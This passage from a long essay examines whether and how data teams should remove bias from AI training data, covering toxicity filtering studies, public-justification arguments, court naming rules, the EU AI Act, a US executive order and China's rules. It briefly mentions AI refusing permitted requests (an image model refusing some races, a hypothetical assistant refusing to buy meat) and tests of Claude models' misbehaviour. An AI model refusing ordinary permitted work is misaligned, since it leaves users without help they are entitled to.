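Chance may explain some of these differences, because Yahia and colleagues compared only one model for each of the 25 mixtures. When they compared ten smaller models trained on the same data but with different random choices, overall scores on one test varied by 3.9 points, and scores for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19.4 points. The results do show that a team can't assume ordinary filtering will reduce bias. Nobody designed these mixtures to remove stereotypes, so a deliberate attempt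 might still succeed.

### Less toxic text, less recognition of it

Filtering has a clearer effect on toxic language. In *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021) wrote short hateful statements and used a language model to estimate how likely each was to follow a given document. After applying a blocklist, they removed documents that the statements were too likely to follow. The filtered dataset was only 3.7% smaller than the original. Models trained on it produced less toxic text than models trained on unfiltered data or on data filtered only with the blocklist. They did slightly worse on standard language tests than the models trained on unfiltered data.

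Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2024), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, found another drawback. They trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters each on different selections of text. Some selections left out C4 documents that the toxicity classifier Perspective had scored above a chosen threshold. Stricter filtering made models less likely to write toxic text but also worse at recognising it, so filtering that suits a children's reading tutor would weaken an abuse detector.

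The strictest toxicity filter in the main comparison left 76% of the data and lowered scores on general questions by 2.7% on average. The loss of text may not fully explain the drop, because scores rose by 1.7% when the researchers instead removed the *least* toxic 8% of documents. That model was also the best of all at recognising toxicity. Quality filters improved most scores but unexpectedly made models more likely to write toxic text. Books may be part of the reason, because the quality classifier rates them highly and they contain more profanity and sexual content than most sources.

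Longpre and colleagues trained each model only once, so the smaller differences are uncertain. They conclude that developers should choose pretraining data that help a model recognise toxic text, and use methods applied after pretraining to stop it from generating it.

### Reading without adopting

Gao and colleagues had made a more general version of this argument in *The Pile*. They called it "unproductive" to address objectionable output through the training set. A person who reads a racist text doesn't immediately adopt its views, and they thought a capable model should likewise be able to understand such a text, decide to ignore it, and even learn from it what not to say. They admitted that the technology wasn't ready, and they left some material out of the Pile.

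The comparison with a human reader has two weaknesses. First, an adult usually has views before reading a racist text, while a model starts pretraining with none and gets the same reward for predicting racist sentences as for predicting any others. Its ability to reject racist views has to come from elsewhere, such as post-training, the later stages that shape how a model behaves. Second, people can reject a view and still absorb the association behind it. In Johnson's story about applicants in mathematics, Ms. O sincerely believes in equality but still finds Mary less suitable.

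In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether training a model on toxic text makes it easier to correct. They trained models of about a billion parameters on C4 and added different amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic, including steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from patterns linked to toxicity while it generates text. The table gives toxicity scores from Perspective, on a scale of 0 to 100.

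| Correction after pretraining | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Telling the model to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferences between answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Without correction, the 4chan model was more toxic than the other model. After each type of correction it was less toxic, though fine-tuning on example answers made little difference. Li and colleagues think training on more toxic text makes a model represent toxicity more separately from other ideas, so developers can suppress it with less damage to everything else. Weak steering of the 4chan model gave a lower toxicity score than strong steering of the other model, and did less harm to general text prediction. The benefit from steering began to shrink when 4chan text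 made up more than 10% of the training data.

This supports Gao and colleagues only if someone applies the correction. A user who trains on the unfiltered data and skips the correction gets the worse of the two uncorrected models. The experiment also used small models and measured toxic language, which is easier to detect than an unfair preference between two polite job applications.

*RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) found that further training on selected text made models less toxic when they wrote freely, but that prompts could still lead them to produce toxic text. Post-training has improved since then. In "Teaching Claude Why" (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. This cut the models' own misbehaviour to about zero in a test built on fictional dilemmas, even though giving advice is quite different from facing the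 dilemma. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved test scores but not the results of separate audits.

Jack Lindsey, also at Anthropic, is less optimistic, warning in "Interpretability team priorities update" (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Together, the two accounts suggest that post-training can teach a model to reject what it has read, but that developers can't count on it to do so in every situation.

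Neither account is mainly about stereotypes, but Yahia and colleagues did measure them and found that post-training changed overall scores very little. They conclude that developers need to reduce bias during pretraining. However, their main tests compare the probabilities of sentences, and a model that assigns a higher probability to "lazy" than to "diligent" in a sentence about Italians may still refuse to call Italians lazy when asked. Post-training may have taught the model to refuse while leaving the association in place. That would be enough for many conversations, but perhaps not for a program that ranks job applicants without having to give reasons.

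### Narrow subjects and widespread habits

The strongest evidence for removing data comes from experiments on dangerous knowledge rather than bias. In 2025 and 2026, researchers filtered pretraining data to remove text about a narrow, dangerous subject, such as biology useful for making weapons. The resulting models knew much less about the subject and did about as well on most other things. In some cases, further training didn't easily restore the missing knowledge. Changing the training data can therefore be very effective, at least when the aim is to keep a model from knowing something.

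Such filters work because detailed technical knowledge appears in relatively few documents, and experts can describe what to look for. Most of the remaining text does little to help a model reconstruct that knowledge. Stereotypes are usually much more widespread. If 9,000 of 10,000 sentences about nurses use "she" and 100 of those are insulting, deleting the insults lowers the share that use "she" only from 90% to 89.9% (8,900 of 9,900). The remaining sentences with "she" are ones like "the nurse said she would be back at four". No one would think of them as harmful, but a model can learn from them that nurses are women.

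Some social biases are specific enough to filter out of training data. A team could search for a particular racist forgery, or for the false claim that Black patients feel less pain. But articles that refute the claim also repeat it, and a model trained without them might not recognise the error when a doctor makes it. It would be better to delete only the texts that endorse the claim, though this requires a filter that can distinguish them from refutations.

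For widespread associations, adding text looks more promising than deleting it. The small-model experiment reduced gender bias without anyone having to identify the sentences that caused it. But the researchers had to name the association first, and "he" and "she" are unusually easy to swap. "Mosque" and "retired" have no obvious counterparts. Automatic swaps can also make sentences ungrammatical or false. For example, swapping the genders in a history of women's suffrage would add a version in which men campaigned for decades for the vote and women refused to grant it.

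## The argument that no data team should impose its values

When changing the training data does change a model, the data team has influenced how that model treats people who have never heard of the team. Researchers who add a gender-reversed copy of every sentence about nurses, for example, have made a decision for everyone who later asks the model about nurses. Some critics think that a data team has no right to make such decisions, however well the method works. Their argument has four premises:

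1. Choosing a norm for a dataset is a value judgement.
2. Reasonable people disagree about which norm to choose.
3. A widely used dataset carries the team's choice to people who had no say in it.
4. It is wrong to impose contested values on people in this way.

If all four are true, a data team shouldn't remove bias by a norm of its own choosing.

It is hard to deny that choosing a norm involves values, at least for data about people. Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith (2023), in *Language Models*, a guide for general readers, call the question of what makes training data better "a subjective question of values and norms". *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) adds that the examples of good text used to build a quality filter reflect the values of the developers who chose them. It is harder to say when a disagreement counts as reasonable, and when influencing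 people amounts to imposing on them.

### Accusations of bias as demands

The fullest philosophical treatment of these questions comes from bioethics. *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* (Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer, 2025) begins with what people mean when they call an algorithm biased. They could mean only that it is more accurate for one group than for another, but usually they also mean that this difference makes it wrong, at least to some extent, to use the algorithm on everyone. It would be odd to call an algorithm objectionably biased and then add that nobody needs to do anything about it. People who call an algorithm biased in this sense are therefore making a moral demand that someone improve it, compensate the people it harmed or stop using it on everyone.

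Muralidharan and colleagues hold that such a demand needs public justification whenever the person making it has power over others or is trying to exert it, meaning that no one could reasonably disagree with the demand. A legislator may not make people keep the Sabbath, because reasonable people reject the religious traditions that require it. Insisting anyway would be authoritarian, since it would treat others as people one may push around. If someone disagrees unreasonably, they have made a mistake, and making the demand only reminds them of reasons that already apply to them.

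The requirement applies to law, but also to official guidelines, ethics committees and activism. It even applies to someone who corners a technology executive in a restaurant to complain about her company's algorithm, but not to a debate in a philosophy class.

Two people disagree reasonably, on this account, only if they meet four conditions:

- It is rational for them to disagree.
- They would still disagree if both reasoned flawlessly.
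- Neither has better evidence than the other.
- Both have adequate moral motivation.

The photographs of chief executives show how demanding this test is. Someone who wants fewer women in the set fails the condition about evidence if his reason is that he has never seen figures on female managers, and the one about motivation if his reason is that he dislikes women. But the researcher who wants the photographs to match actual executives and the investor who wants them to match qualified managers could meet all four conditions. Each can accept every fact the other cites and even agree that the other's version suits the other's purpose, so they disagree only if they have to share one dataset.

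### A loan and an eye test

Muralidharan and colleagues describe a bank whose algorithm is less likely to lend to members of an ethnic minority. The gap disappears among applicants with the same income, assets, education and credit history. Discrimination in schools, housing and workplaces has left the minority worse off on all of these, so its members really are less likely to repay.

Invented figures show how a gap can disappear in this way. Suppose the bank lends to 80% of applicants with high incomes and 20% of those with low incomes, whatever their ethnic group. If 70% of majority applicants but only 30% of minority applicants have high incomes, the bank will lend to 62% of majority applicants and 38% of minority applicants, even though there is no gap within either income band.

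Some people would call this algorithm unbiased because it predicts repayment accurately. Others would call it biased because it widens an unjust gap in wealth, or because injustice helped determine who can repay. A data team that adjusted the loan records to close the gap would side with the second group.

The paper's main example is a test for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that diabetes causes. Trained staff who examine the scans catch 90% of serious cases, both in an ethnic group, M, and among everyone else. An algorithm catches 97% in group M and 100% among everyone else. Group M does better with the algorithm than with the staff, but it now does worse than everyone else.

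In a second version, the algorithm catches only 89% of the cases in group M, so it misses 110 per 1,000, ten more than the staff would. Muralidharan and colleagues take the staff's 90% as the standard of care, the level of treatment a doctor must provide to avoid negligence. They compare what several theories of justice imply about using each version on all patients.

| Theory of justice | 97% for group M | 89% for group M |
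|---|---|---|
| Strong egalitarian: all inequality is wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Moderate egalitarian: inequality always counts against something | Partly wrong, though the benefits may outweigh this | Wrong |
| Prioritarian: gains to the worst off matter more | Acceptable, though doctors may have a duty to improve it | Wrong, because group M loses |
| Sufficientarian: everyone should have enough | Acceptable, because 97% is enough | Wrong, because it is below the standard of care |
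| Classical liberal: everyone should have a decent minimum | Acceptable | Wrong, because it is below that minimum |
| Libertarian: force, theft and deception are unjust | Acceptable | Wrong, because it deceives patients who expect the standard of care |
| Utilitarian: total well-being matters | The gap itself doesn't matter | Wrong, because using it only on other patients would do more good |

Under several reasonable theories, nothing is wrong with the 97% version, so nobody may call it biased when publicly demanding a remedy. That accusation is legitimate against the 89% version, which is wrong under every theory that the three philosophers count as reasonable.

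The standard of care matters more than the gap between the groups. An algorithm that caught exactly 90% of cases in group M and 100% in the other would have a gap more than three times as large as the 97% version, but the accusation still wouldn't apply to it. If hospitals everywhere adopted tools that caught 98% of cases, the standard of care would probably rise, and the 97% version would no longer meet it.

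A further version shows why the cause of an inequality matters. Group M makes up at least 20% of diabetics but only 7.3% of the patients the staff refer to specialists, because discrimination has pushed many members into insecure work and they can't afford time off for screening. If the staff refer 1,000 patients, 73 are from group M. With the 97% algorithm, the hospital would refer about 79 patients from group M and 1,030 others. Six more members of the group would get help, but its share of referrals would fall to 7.1%. Muralidharan and colleagues think people can reasonably disagree about whether doctors who used the algorithm would do anything wrong, since doctors may have no duty to fix insecure work. Selling concert tickets at a fair price, for example, can widen an unjust inequality without being wrong.

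They conclude that an algorithm is biased against a group if and only if it is less accurate for that group than for others, its use violates even the most permissive reasonable standard of justice, and no one could reasonably deny that its users caused the violation by shirking their responsibilities.

By this definition, the loan algorithm isn't biased as long as it predicts repayment equally well for both groups, however much it widens the gap in wealth. That is odd for a definition meant to be acceptable to every reasonable person. Johnson, who thinks an accurate procedure can still be biased, would presumably reject the definition. The paper argues that a difference in accuracy isn't enough for bias, but it assumes without argument that one is necessary.

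### Whether a data team has comparable power

All of this concerns algorithms and the demands people make of each other in public, so it doesn't directly apply to a team that changes its own dataset. Muralidharan and colleagues say that a chief executive who decides her own company's algorithm is too biased to deploy imposes nothing on anyone. A team that deletes pages from its own collection seems to be in much the same position.

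The requirement applies more directly to outsiders who press a team to remove bias, but it also applies to those who press a team not to remove it. "No data team should impose its values" is itself a moral demand. Leavy and colleagues might reasonably reject it, because they want curators to decide deliberately which ideas about race, gender and class to pass on.

The argument applies to the data team only if the team has power over other people comparable to that of a legislator or an ethics committee. Private organisations can have such power. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) gives the example of social media companies, whose decisions about which posts to remove affect a large part of public speech. Binns (2017), in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, applies the ideal of public justification to organisations that make decisions with algorithms, and argues that they owe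 justifications to the people they judge. The bank would owe a justification to its loan applicants, but the data team doesn't decide their applications.

Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, suggest a way to tell when a builder's values become coercive. They imagine an AI assistant that refuses to buy meat. A customer who can easily use another assistant, or go to the shop, is no more coerced than someone whose local supermarket sells only vegan food. If everyone had to shop through that assistant, the refusal would restrict what people could eat, and the people who set its rules would need to justify them.

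On this test, a team that releases one dataset among many has little power over developers. If a university group publishes a set of executive photographs with 40% women, a company that prefers equal numbers can use another set or make its own. The group has expressed a view about what the photographs should show, and others can ignore it.

The case is different for a dataset that most models use. *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (Baack, 2024) calls Common Crawl a foundational building block for language models and finds little evidence that developers reflect on the implications of using it. Refined versions of it supplied more than 80% of the training text for GPT-3 and Meta's Llama, according to *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025). Teams also copy each other's filters, as the Olmo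 team did with its blocklists. A developer who dislikes those lists can return to the original crawls, but this takes a great deal of computing. *FineWeb2* (2025), a multilingual dataset, required processing almost 100 crawls.

Even a wide choice of datasets gives power only to the people who choose among them. A job applicant can't ask an employer to use a model trained on different data, but can apply to other employers, who may use different models. Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, argue that a single employer who rejects someone for an arbitrary reason, such as the colour of their shoelaces, usually doesn't wrong them. They argue that the moral problem arises when one algorithm, or several trained on the same data, shuts the same person out of a whole line of work. They note that more than a third of the Fortune 100, the largest US companies, used the same program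 to screen candidates.

Suppose ten employers each use a hiring model that wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants. If the models' mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all ten reject a given qualified applicant is one in ten billion. If the models all make the same mistakes because they learned from the same data, the chance is one in ten. Real cases fall in between, since developers mix data and train models in different ways. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) responds to this danger by arguing for variety in the algorithms that control people's opportunities.

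The premise about power is therefore weak for an ordinary dataset and much stronger for a dominant one. But the danger Creel and Hellman describe comes from everyone relying on the same source, and it would exist even if the team that made the source had never tried to remove bias.

### Whether the requirement proves too much

Reasonable people disagree about nearly every moral question, so a ban on contested demands might rule out most laws and most accusations of bias. Muralidharan and colleagues reply that their four conditions are hard to meet. They think only bad reasoning or missing evidence could lead someone to reject the teaching of evolution, certain carbon taxes or compulsory vaccination in a pandemic like COVID-19.

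Muralidharan and colleagues' defence of compulsory vaccination shows how hard it is to prove a disagreement unreasonable. They calculate that about 1% of Americans who caught COVID-19 died, while drunk drivers killed other people at a rate of about 0.02%. They argue that since no reasonable view permits drunk driving, none permits going unvaccinated, which is much riskier by these figures. However, the 1% is the risk to a person who has already caught the disease, and the comparison with drunk driving requires the risk that an unvaccinated person will infect and kill somebody else. Compulsory vaccination may still be justified, but someone who rejects this argument for it hasn't necessarily reasoned badly.

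The same objection arises over libertarians, who allow almost anything except force, theft and deception. If their view is reasonable, it might seem that nobody may call an algorithm biased for rejecting Black applicants while lending to white applicants with identical finances. The reply is that libertarianism is mainly about when coercion is justified. Many libertarians think private discrimination is wrong but the law shouldn't punish it, and they can accept social pressure against it. A libertarian who sees nothing wrong with discrimination would have to show that it involves neither harm nor disrespect, or that these don't matter. Muralidharan and colleagues doubt that anyone can show this, so they treat that version of libertarianism as unreasonable.

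This answer protects the clearest cases, but a data team that relied on it would have to decide whose views count as reasonable. Someone who disagreed with the team could dispute that decision too.

### The advantage of the least demanding view

If a demand must be acceptable to every reasonable person, the people who want the least can veto anything stricter. Muralidharan and colleagues accept this consequence. They write that the least demanding reasonable theory prevails in public settings, because enforcing a stricter one would impose some people's will on others.

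Barrett and Schmidt (2024), in *Moral Uncertainty and Public Justification*, think this gives too little weight to the cost of doing nothing. They discuss laws, but say that much of their reasoning extends to other institutions. A government that enforces only what all reasonable people accept will enforce fewer unjust laws, but also fewer just ones. Failing to enforce a just law usually isn't disastrous, because reasonable people tend to agree on preventing disasters. But they may not agree when they dispute whether something matters at all. Some reasonable people think that animals have no moral status and would reject a tax on meat. If they are wrong, giving them a veto allows enormous suffering.

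Suppose a data team thinks there is a 40% chance that releasing loan records without correcting for past discrimination would be a serious wrong, which it scores at 100. It also thinks there is a 60% chance that correcting them would be a minor wrong, which it scores at 10. The expected wrong is 40 if the team leaves the records alone and 6 if it corrects them, so it should correct them, even though it thinks that this is probably a mistake. But the team chose those numbers, and people who disagree about the records would probably disagree about the numbers too.

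Barrett and Schmidt conclude that public justification is a weighty principle that very high stakes can override. They also set a low bar for it, since a law can be justified to people who consider it better than nothing, even if they don't think it is the best one. A dataset that kept every photograph and supplied weights for 10%, 40% and 50% women might meet that standard for the researcher, the investor and the company, though none of them would have designed it that way. A team that only announced its reasons for choosing 40% would not have justified the choice to them. *All you need is…. justification* (Muralidharan and Savulescu, 2026) ranks justification above transparency in a related debate about algorithms.

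### Leaving the data as found

The argument against imposing values seems to imply that a data team should leave web data alone. Doing so is technically possible. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports experiments with loosely filtered text and calls pretraining "surprisingly resilient". But uncorrected data still favour some people's writing over others'.

Common Crawl aims not to curate what it collects, but it leaves out pages that require a login. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) points out that this excludes much of social media. Website owners also decide what crawlers can collect. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti checked 3,668 news outlets and found that 58% of those rated politically neutral blocked OpenAI's crawler, compared with 19.6% of left-leaning and 4.1% of right-leaning outlets. A developer who respected these blocks would keep about 42 of every 100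 neutral outlets and 96 of every 100 right-leaning ones. The study also found that 55.4% of outlets with a record of factual accuracy blocked the crawler, compared with 3.7% of unreliable ones.

These figures don't transfer directly to Common Crawl, which uses a different crawler, and the ratings come from a website whose idea of "neutral" others might dispute. However, the contents of FineWeb, a dataset made from Common Crawl, changed in the same direction. Text from outlets rated highly factual fell from 0.46% of the 2020 release to 0.26% of the 2025 release, while the share from strongly partisan sites rose. But the share of text that scored well for educational value also grew. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti call on developers to intervene so that models don't absorb the polarisation.

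Someone who wants to leave the data alone could reply that causing harm is worse than allowing it. Many moral theories include this asymmetry, and Barrett and Schmidt use it to support a presumption against coercive laws. But a government can refrain from acting by passing no law, while a data team could do so only by releasing nothing. A team that collects billions of pages, converts them to text and publishes the result has acted, whether or not it filtered for bias.

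Passing on the raw data doesn't remove the choice either. Common Crawl leaves filtering to model developers, who often use a ready-made filtered version. The Mozilla Foundation's *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* criticises the popular versions for using simple filters that remove pornography and menu text but miss many other problems. It holds both Common Crawl and the developers responsible.

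If every available version of a dataset favours some contested norm, it can't be wrong merely to release one that does. So the argument has to be the narrower one that a team shouldn't impose a contested norm when it could serve its users while imposing less. A team could often do this by keeping the original data available or offering more than one version, but not by relabelling uncorrected web data as neutral.

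### Removals that most people accept

Some removals don't seem to impose contested values. Hardly anyone would defend keeping stolen bank passwords in a public dataset, and the few who did would probably fail the condition about moral motivation.

*Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) proposes a similar division for AI systems in general. It argues that developers should insist on competence, factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and let systems vary in language, conventions and the many value trade-offs that meet those minimum standards. It acknowledges the objection that the standards are themselves a product of culture. This objection applies most strongly to lawfulness, since an article criticising a king is legal in one country and a crime in another. A data team that removed whatever any government prohibits would impose the strictest censors' values on everyone.

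Agreement may also cover too little. Steingrüber and Baum worry that everyone an AI system affects might agree only on a "lowest common normative denominator", which would not be enough to guide the system. For example, everyone could agree to fix the errors in the executive photographs without agreeing on what share of the photographs should show women.

The data team might have a stronger duty if the model in the eye test catches only 89% of cases in group M because its training data include too few scans from that group. Using that model on all patients is wrong under every theory in the table, so a hospital may insist that the team add scans before the hospital uses the model on group M. At 97%, the hospital would have no such right under the public justification requirement. The team could still choose to add more scans, because reasonable disagreement limits only what people may demand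 of each other.

### Data for different communities

Another answer is to make more datasets, since much of the problem may come from one dataset serving everyone. Serrano and colleagues predict and hope that researchers will find better ways to customise training data for different communities and uses, instead of assuming that one standard of quality applies everywhere. They contrast this with the common belief that one large model will eventually be best for everything. For example, a fishing community could keep the informal posts about tides and nets that a filter for educational value would discard, while a law firm could leave them out.

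Customised data would weaken the premise that people have no say. This fits Steingrüber and Baum's view that a choice between differently designed systems can prevent coercion. Some tools for customising data already exist. *FineWeb2* adapts a single filtering method to more than 1,000 languages. Essential-Web, another dataset, labels web pages in twelve ways, including topic and difficulty, so that developers can select what they need. *Unlocking Latent Value* (2026) adds labels for how quickly a text goes out of date and how specific it is to a culture. Someone still has to decide what the labels mean, but ignoring a label is easier for a user who disagrees with it than recovering a page that a filter has deleted.

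People who speak the same language still have different values, and disagree about religion, politics and whose writing is worth keeping. If the leaders of a religious school commissioned a dataset that left out every mention of same-sex relationships, gay pupils there would have no more say over it than over one from a distant company, and they might find it harder to avoid. Small communities may also not have written enough text to train a capable model, and would then have to start from one trained mostly on other people's writing.

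Customisation also gives the most freedom to whoever pays for it. A bank could choose the loan records that suit its business, and the applicants it rejects would still have no say. They would benefit only if another bank had chosen differently.

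## Standards set by law, governments and affected people

If a data team has no right to choose a contested norm for everyone, it could adopt one set by someone who does. Courts have long decided what the public may read about the people in court records, and governments have begun to write rules for AI. The people affected could also choose the norm themselves. Any of these might give the team a norm with more authority than its own, if that norm is precise enough to follow and hard to abuse.

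### Rules borrowed from courts

Courts that publish their judgments have much the same problem as developers who assemble training data. Their files contain names, medical histories and racial slurs, and they have to decide which of these to release. For *Pile of Law*, Henderson, Krass and colleagues (2022) collected about 256 gigabytes of legal and government text from 35 sources. They propose that developers learn from how courts and agencies handle such material, since judges and legislators worked out the rules for it in public.

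Henderson and colleagues compared several legal systems and found that none normally lets courts publish account numbers, birth dates or identity numbers, and that nearly all protect the identities of minors. Developers have often done less. The same researchers looked at five major training datasets, including C4, the Pile and the data for GPT-3, and found that none of the five teams filtered out private information.

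On other questions the legal systems disagree:

| Courts | Names in civil cases | Criminal records of adults |
|---|---|---|
| US federal | Public | Stay public, with very rare exceptions |
| Canada | Public | Courts may seal them after a period of good behaviour |
| China | Public, except in certain kinds of case | Public since 2016 |
| Germany | Removed | Sealed a few years after the sentence ends |

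Suppose a dataset includes an old court report about a man who served a sentence for theft and has committed no crime since. A team that followed the US rule would keep his name, because Americans put a high value on open courts, while one that followed the German rule would delete it to give him a fresh start. Henderson and colleagues suggest treating the US rules as a minimum and then looking to the country whose trade-offs match the team's own, but that choice still depends on the team's values.

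Naming practices also vary within a country. In the United States, about 26% of decisions from a Department of Labor appeals board named a doctor, compared with 0.36% from the board that hears veterans' appeals, although both boards judge how disabled someone is. Henderson and colleagues attribute the difference to fraud by doctors, which is more common in workers' compensation and gives the public more reason to know who the doctors are.

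A model can learn from examples some of the legal distinctions about when to hide a person's name. The US Board of Immigration Appeals prints some applicants' names and replaces others with initials. Researchers hid the names and trained a model to predict whether the board had used a name or initials, then added sentences to unrelated biographies. Saying that a person had sought asylum or suffered torture made the model more likely to predict initials, and mentioning a crime made it less likely. This matches federal regulations, which protect information about asylum seekers but allow officials to disclose it in criminal proceedings.

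Courts also distinguish between using a slur and quoting one. Professional rules in the United States, Canada and Britain forbid judges and lawyers to use racist language, but a judge in a discrimination case may quote exactly what a supervisor called an employee. Existing filters can't reliably make this distinction. Henderson and colleagues ran four toxicity filters on a sentence from each of two US Supreme Court decisions. *Loving v. Virginia* (1967) quoted a ban on interracial marriage while striking it down, and *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857) held that Black Americans descended from slaves were not citizens. All four filters rated the sentence from *Loving* as more toxic.

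*Dred Scott* also shows that the law can be unjust. Henderson and colleagues don't call legal rules optimal, and they expect developers to go beyond them in some cases. The rules are also limited as a guide for data teams, because a court can hear a person's reasons for wanting to be called "Jane Doe", but a team with billions of pages cannot. The law is precise about account numbers but offers little guidance on stereotypes. For example, no court rule settles how many photographs of executives should show women. Lawyers may not use slurs, but some feel obliged to rely on stereotypes when this helps a client.

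### Europe's duty to look for bias

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) regulates bias in the training data of systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including programs that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Developers of these systems must examine their data for biases that are likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. They must take appropriate measures to prevent and reduce the biases they find.

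Article 10 therefore provides part of the missing standard. EU discrimination law prohibits rules that seem neutral but put an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage, unless they are an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. The bank whose algorithm lends to 62% of majority applicants and 38% of minority applicants would have to justify relying on income. It might succeed, since lenders have a legitimate interest in being repaid.

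Article 10 also requires data to be "sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose, with suitable statistical properties for the people on whom it will be used. A lender in Lisbon therefore could not simply rely on records from Chicago. But the article doesn't specify how to represent Lisbon's applicants. If 2% of them belong to a minority, a miniature with 10,000 records would contain 200 from that minority. A coverage sample of the same size might include 1,000, to give the model enough examples to learn from. A lender could argue that either dataset is sufficiently representative.

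Technical standards could fill such gaps, but they are late. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law amending the Act, gives the delay as one reason compliance has been harder than expected. The amending law came into force in July 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that it moved the deadlines for many high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028. So as of December 2026, the duty to examine data for bias is law, but developers don't yet have to comply with it.

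The omnibus keeps that duty and widens a related permission. To find out whether a hiring program disadvantages an ethnic minority, a developer usually needs to know which applicants belong to it, but European privacy law restricts the use of such information. The original Act let developers of high-risk systems use this information to detect and correct bias. A new Article 4a, included in the marked-up text of the Act published by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026), extends the permission to developers of other AI systems and models and to organisations that use AI, but does not require them to look for bias.

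Developers may use sensitive data to correct bias only if other data, including artificial or anonymous data, would not work. They may not let other parties see the sensitive data, and must delete it once they have corrected the bias or the permitted storage period ends, whichever comes first. These conditions protect the people in the records, but they also make it hard for an outsider to repeat the check for bias. An applicant who wants to know whether the developer removed the bias may have to rely on the developer's written account or on a regulator.

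The European rules have a strong claim to legitimacy because elected representatives voted on them and people can challenge their application in court. The European Parliament passed the omnibus by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (*AI Act*, 2026). The rules also tie the search for bias to a system's purpose and to existing discrimination law, which leaves officials less room to invent a new orthodoxy. However, they leave much of the judgement to developers, who have to decide how representative the data must be.

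### The American order on "unbiased AI"

In the United States, *Executive Order 14319* (Trump, 2025) requires federal agencies to buy only language models developed according to two "Unbiased AI Principles". Under the first, truth-seeking, a model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and indicate uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, forbids developers from intentionally encoding partisan or ideological judgements in a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them.

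Many people could accept those principles as worded. The order also cites a model that refused to make pictures celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for people of other races. Most people would say that model failed to treat like cases alike. But the order names only one ideology, "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI), and lists unconscious bias, systemic racism and "transgenderism" among its concepts. Suppose a federal employee asks a model why Ms. O, who sincerely believes in equality, underrates Mary's mathematics. A psychologist might well mention unconscious bias. The order doesn't make clear whether a model that gave the same answer would be pursuing the truth or promoting a dogma.

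The word "intentionally" also matters, because it could lead the neutrality principle to favour whatever imbalance the data already contain. The order treats manipulating racial or sexual representation in a model's output as part of DEI, and agencies may choose to apply the principles to image generators. If a developer adjusted a generator so that half the executives it drew were women, an official could call that deliberate change ideological. A developer who left the web's photographs alone might get almost nothing but men without intending to. Pictures of the Founding Fathers, another of the order's examples, can be matched to a historical record, but a request for "a chief executive" has no single correct picture.

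Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies how to carry out the order. His memo repeats the neutrality principle without mentioning DEI. Agencies had to update their purchasing rules by March 2026 and must request four things from sellers:

- a policy on acceptable uses
- a summary of the model, the system or the data
- guides for users
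- a way for users to report outputs that break the principles

A seller could apparently comply without publishing a separate account of its training data, because the summary can describe the model or the system instead of the data. An agency that wants more can ask about training, or about the results of tests that compare answers to paired political questions.

The order regulates what models produce more than the data they learn from. Sellers can meet its requirement to be transparent about ideological judgements by disclosing a model's standing instructions, specifications or test results. The government objects strongly to one set of values, but it still lets developers build in ideological judgements if users can readily see them. Advocates of disclosure recommend a similar approach for datasets.

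Agencies have since applied the principles in different ways. In late September 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the government, issued a contract clause that mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on ideological judgements. Sellers must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions accurately and objectively, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). But the government may still test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and for any other factor it chooses, and suspend its use at any time. The clause took effect on 19 October. A day later, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026), the Pentagon sent purchasing staff a memo reminding them that compliance with the White House's principles was mandatory and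 giving them template contract language.

A company can avoid these terms by not selling to the government, so they are less coercive than a law covering everyone. However, companies often sell much the same model to all their customers, so changes made to satisfy a large buyer may reach the rest. The principles are also less stable than legislation. A later president could revoke the order, and Vought's memo expires in December 2027 unless his office extends it. But a dataset that a team rebuilt to suit one administration could remain in use long after the next takes office.

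### China's rules on content

China regulates both the training data and the output of generative AI. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in effect since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers must take effective steps to make their training data more truthful, accurate, objective and diverse. They must also guard against discrimination by ethnicity, belief, sex, age and other traits when they select data. The Measures require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid output that undermines national unity or incites people to overthrow the state.

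A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, adds detail and took effect in November 2025. It is formally a recommendation, but it gives providers a yardstick for the security assessments that regulators expect. The standard builds on a 2024 technical document, under which providers were to check a random sample before collecting from a source, and to reject the whole source if more than 5% of it was "illegal or unhealthy" information.

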